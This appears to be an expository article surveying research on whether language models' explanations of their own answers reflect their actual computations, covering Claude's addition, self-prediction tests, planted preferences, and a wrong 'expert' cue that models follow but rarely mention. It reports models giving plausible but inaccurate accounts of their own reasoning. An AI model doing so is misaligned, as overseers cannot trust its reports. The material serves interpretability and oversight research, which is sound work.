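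A network's explanations of its own answers raise the same problem, except that the reporter is asked about the network's steps instead of the vault. One kind of reporter would put those steps into words, while another would give whatever account a person would find natural for that answer.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other works out the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the paths lead to 95.

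When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the sum again in this conversation and found the same paths, so the model had not switched to the school method.

The model describes the school method, as a human simulator would. As long as the model adds correctly, this account predicts all its answers, so a behaviourist would accept it. On the mechanistic view, the account is wrong about the carry, although its first step resembles the last-digit path. The researchers attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain sums by imitating written explanations but learned to add through a separate process of adjusting weights to produce correct answers.

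This is one sum in one model, and the tracing method recovers only part of a computation, so it could have missed a carry. But the apparent carry in Llama 3.1 8B shows how easily researchers can find one the model doesn't use. The question "how did you get that?" is also ambiguous, since people often answer it with a method the listener can check.

### Privileged access

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) introduces *privileged access* with the example of hunger. People can tell they are hungry without watching themselves, but others must infer it from signs such as facial expressions. A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if its report uses internal information that an outside observer lacks.

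A model can report accurately on itself without drawing on the process it describes. Some models can report their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes experiments in which these reports followed the style of the text the model had written, rather than the actual setting. A different model that read the same text could infer the temperature just as well.

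The standard test comes from *Looking Inward* (2024). Researchers train one model to predict its own behaviour, and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from the same records. If the first model predicts itself better, it may be using information that the records don't contain. But it may just be the better learner, so researchers should repeat the comparison with the roles reversed. Mayne and colleagues applied similar logic when they replaced models' explanations with ones written by other models and measured the change in Normalized Simulatability Gain.

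### Preferences that nobody could guess

Another approach is to give a model reasons that common sense would not suggest. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on the choices of 100 imaginary agents. Each agent made one type of decision, between two options that differed in five attributes. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between condos, which differed in attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each agent five random weights between −100 and 100, and the agent chose the option with the higher value of

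*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

where each *x* is one of the option's attributes, put on a common scale, and each *w* is the agent's weight for it. The models saw 50 choices per agent but never the weights. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

After this training, the researchers had each model make 50 new choices for each agent and estimated the weights that best explained them. In separate sessions, they asked the model how heavily it would weigh each attribute. The model could not see its earlier choices, so it could not infer the weights from them.

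| Correlation between reported weights and weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, not trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after training on correct reports for other agents | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models had to guess, and their reports were almost unrelated to the weights that the trained models used, so common sense cannot explain the second row. Still, a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29).

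Practice at reporting also improved the models' reports about agents whose preferences the researchers had not instilled. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of access, because an outsider could probably guess many of the preferences a model would attribute to these agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal.

Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training on Macbeth's choices might have had two separate effects, making the model choose low ceilings for Macbeth and making it say that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The model's report would then be accurate without drawing on the process that makes the choices. The study also did not include an outside model that had learned from the same 5,000 choices.

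Even a perfect report of the weights would leave the model's steps open, because the researchers estimated the weights from its choices alone.

### Training models to explain their own computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on a fixed copy of a target model, then trained several models, including outside models, to predict the results. The tasks included predicting how an interchange intervention would change the target's output and how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: A". A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the output would change and what the output would be.

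With Qwen3-8B as the target, the share of correct predictions was:

| Task | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Qwen's advantage on hints is large, but Qwen could have gained it by working out what it would answer without the hint. Llama can also work through the question, but it would tend to reach its own answer rather than Qwen's. This self-simulation is a form of privileged access because it relies on the model's own weights, but it reveals only what the model would output. The untrained model scored low, so this ability, whatever its source, may not appear without training.

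A third task was to describe what kind of text activates a given direction in the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues fed the direction into the explaining model as a list of numbers. A language-model judge gave Llama 3.1 8B 76.2 out of 100 for its descriptions and Qwen3-8B 70.3. But Llama 3 8B, an older and separate model, scored 77.0. Models did better the more their activations resembled the target's. The researchers also raised the score of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B from 63.9 to 74.1 by first fitting a map from the target's activations to the larger model's. On this task, the advantage seems to come from representing information much as the target does, which a closely related model can do as well as the target itself.

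Other comparisons disagree about whether there is an advantage at all. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. The outside model predicted each target as well as the target predicted itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no evidence of an advantage in 21 open models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) does report privileged access in frontier models, but performance did not carry over straightforwardly from one model or task to another. These mixed results support the conclusion of a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

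### When old labels conflict with current behaviour

If a model has merely memorised a report about itself, the report should stay the same when its behaviour changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this in four steps:

1. They ran Qwen3-8B on inputs with and without a cue, such as a hint, and wrote explanations of the form "the response would change to B" if the cue were removed.
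2. They trained the model to give these explanations, with a penalty for departing from its original answers.
3. The training still changed some of its answers, so some of the explanations it had learned were no longer true. The researchers ran the new model with and without the cue to find out which explanations were true now.
4. They checked whether the new model's explanations matched its old behaviour or its current behaviour.

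The training minimised

error on the old explanations + λ × departure from the original answers

with λ set to 1 in the main experiments. In cases where the old explanation conflicted with current behaviour, the model's explanations followed its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints on multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements of people in Reddit posts, and 63% for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. The model had never seen labels for its new behaviour. Simple memorisation would have favoured the old explanations, since those were the ones it was trained to give.

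New behaviour might have been easier for any model to explain, so Guo and colleagues trained another copy of the original Qwen3-8B to explain the changed model. On the hint task, this copy was right 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the changed model explaining itself. The difference is good evidence that the changed model's explanations used something in its own weights.

Without the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted much further and its explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. The researchers suspected that the explanations would track the changing behaviour only if most of the training explanations remained true of the model. To test this, they rewrote the labels at every step so that a fixed share matched current behaviour. The model's explanations tracked its behaviour when that share was 70% or more, but became much less accurate at 60% or less.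 An experiment with different learning rates gave evidence against this account, so the cause is still partly unclear.

The labels could describe a different model. Labels from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. When the researchers used only Llama's labels but kept Qwen's behaviour close to the original, Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's. However, their accuracy on Qwen's own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%.

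The researchers also looked for a connection inside the network. They took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not the other. They performed interchange interventions, which they call activation patching, at many layers and word positions. For each intervention, they measured how far the answer moved from the model's answer on the base question to its answer on the source question, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (a complete switch). They measured the movement of the explanation in the same way. Across positions, the two movements had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty.

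Some correlation is expected because the explanation prompt contains the original question, so a swap that transfers much of the question should affect both outputs. The increase over 0.527 is therefore more informative than the 0.89 alone. It suggests that answers and explanations came to depend on the same places in the network, as they would under self-simulation. It does not show that the explanation used the same information there in the same way. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also proposes shared computation as the criterion for introspection, partly because researchers can test for it without interpreting the report's content.

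### Reports that could come from the input

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, show that a test can seem to require access to a model's internal states when it doesn't. They re-examined an experiment in which a model saw sentences labelled according to its own internal states and then predicted the labels of new sentences. A classifier given only the numerical codes for the words, before the network had processed them, predicted the labels as well as the model did. Although the labels came from internal states, they also reflected properties of the sentences that could be found without access to those states.

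They then scrambled the sentences' original labels, which marked moral violations, and fitted a direction in the model's activations to the scrambled labels. New labels based on this direction still depended on the model's internal states but no longer matched an obvious feature of the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label.

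A second experiment avoids this problem because researchers change the model's internal states directly. They add a direction representing a concept and ask the model whether it detects an injected "thought". Claude models sometimes succeeded at this in earlier work. Singh and colleagues reproduced the result with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, then added a condition in which they changed only the prompt, for instance by telling the model it was obsessed with a concept. Both models often reported these prompts as injections. When Llama could answer that the prompt, the internal state or nothing had been changed, it did little better than chance. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach a model to tell the two conditions apart.

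They also hold that privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeded a threshold. Its reports might be reliable, but nothing in it would represent its internal states *as* internal states. That distinction matters for claims about self-awareness, but an auditor who wants to know which rule a network follows only needs the report to depend on the rule and change correctly when the rule changes.

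### A cue that explanations leave out

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks whether a model's explanation depends on a known cause of its answer. The cause was a sentence placed before a multiple-choice question: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." X was always wrong. In three small models, the sentence raised the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22% without it. When the models were prompted to explain why they had chosen X, the expert's opinion appeared as a reason in 0.4 to 6.4% of cases.

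These explanations are poor guides to the models' behaviour, but their omission of the cue is consistent with two possibilities. The model may generate the explanation without using the cue, making up a reason from the answer. Or the cue may affect the explanation without being mentioned, for example by influencing which other reason the model gives. More transcripts cannot distinguish these possibilities, so Eftekharizadeh examined model internals.

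One test transferred internal states from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This changed the model's next-word probabilities by 0.194, but states from a run with a different cue changed them by almost as much, 0.189. With the prompts properly aligned, the difference between cues was indistinguishable from zero. The change is therefore not evidence that the explanation used the cue, since inserting states from another run evidently disturbed the explanation whatever cue they carried.

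The main test looked for a direction in the internal states that encoded which option the expert had named. In Llama 3.2 3B, this direction predicted the option with an *R*² of 0.95 on held-out questions. Eftekharizadeh removed the part of the state along this direction and measured how far the start of the explanation moved towards what the model would have produced with a different cue, counting the effect of changing the cue itself as 100%. The explanation moved by 0.28%, the largest shift in the study. This was clearly larger than the effect of random directions chosen to match the general shape of the activations, so it would have counted as a success by the usual control.

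Eftekharizadeh then added a stricter control. He scrambled the labels recording which option each cue had named, fitted a direction to them by the same procedure, and removed that direction instead. The scrambled labels contained no information about the cue, but removing the directions fitted to them still reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. He had decided in advance that this share had to be reliably below 50%. The edits were similar in size, so a larger edit could not explain the result. Most of the apparent effect of the cue therefore came from the fitting and editing procedure.

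| Model | Rise in the cued answer | Strongest effect of editing the cue direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 points | none detected | fails |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.0 points | about 0.01% | fails |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.8 points | 0.28% | fails |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.7 points | about 0.05% | passes one test |

Llama 3.2 1B passed when Eftekharizadeh replaced the part of the state along the cue direction with its value under a different cue. The effect exceeded both controls in all three repetitions. But the replacement changed the state about three times as much as the scrambled control and about twelve times as much as the random one, and a larger edit might have a larger effect whatever it encodes. When he removed the direction instead, the edits were of similar size and he found no clear effect. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer in the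 prompt, so the model might have been responding to agreement rather than to the option named.

Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failures only that access is "not established". Each edit changed one direction at one position, in a layer chosen because the cue was easiest to read there. The model might use the cue in its explanation through several positions at once, or in a non-linear form. The sentence about the expert also remained in the prompt, where later computation could still draw on it directly. A failed control therefore removes a reason to believe in access but is only weak evidence against it. The prompt also fixed the answer at X even when the model would have chosen something else, so the model was sometimes explaining a choice it had not made.

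### Designs that separate access from a good guess

A correct self-explanation has several possible sources besides the process it describes, and each calls for a different control.

| Other source of a correct report | Control |
|---|---|
| common sense about likely reasons | plant random preferences, and ask a copy of the model that never learned them |
| the model's own earlier answers | ask for the report in a separate session |
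| patterns in records of the model's behaviour | train an outside model on the same records |
| properties of the input | train a classifier that sees only the input |
| a memorised report | change the behaviour without supplying new explanations |

The outside models used for comparison should include a close relative of the target, since Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1 8B's internal states as well as Llama 3.1 8B did. Researchers can also test how well a model's self-description fits other models. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' self-descriptions fitted other models about as well as they fitted the models that gave them, which suggests that much of their content was generic.

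Changing the behaviour is probably the most useful of these designs, because a report that draws on the process has to change when the behaviour does. It works best alongside an outside explainer, as in Guo and colleagues' study, since otherwise the report might match the new behaviour only because that behaviour is easier to guess. In experiments on internal states, researchers should include a scrambled direction and edits of equal size as controls. They should also predict how the report will change, because a human simulator that uses internal states as random numbers would respond to almost any edit.

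These designs can show that a report depends on the model's own weights, but a model can pass most of them by simulating its own answers. By simulating what it would answer without a hint, a model can correctly report the hint's influence, but simulation alone cannot reveal which steps it used when different steps lead to the same answer. If Claude simulated its answer to 36 + 59, it would get 95 again whether or not any part of the network had carried a one.
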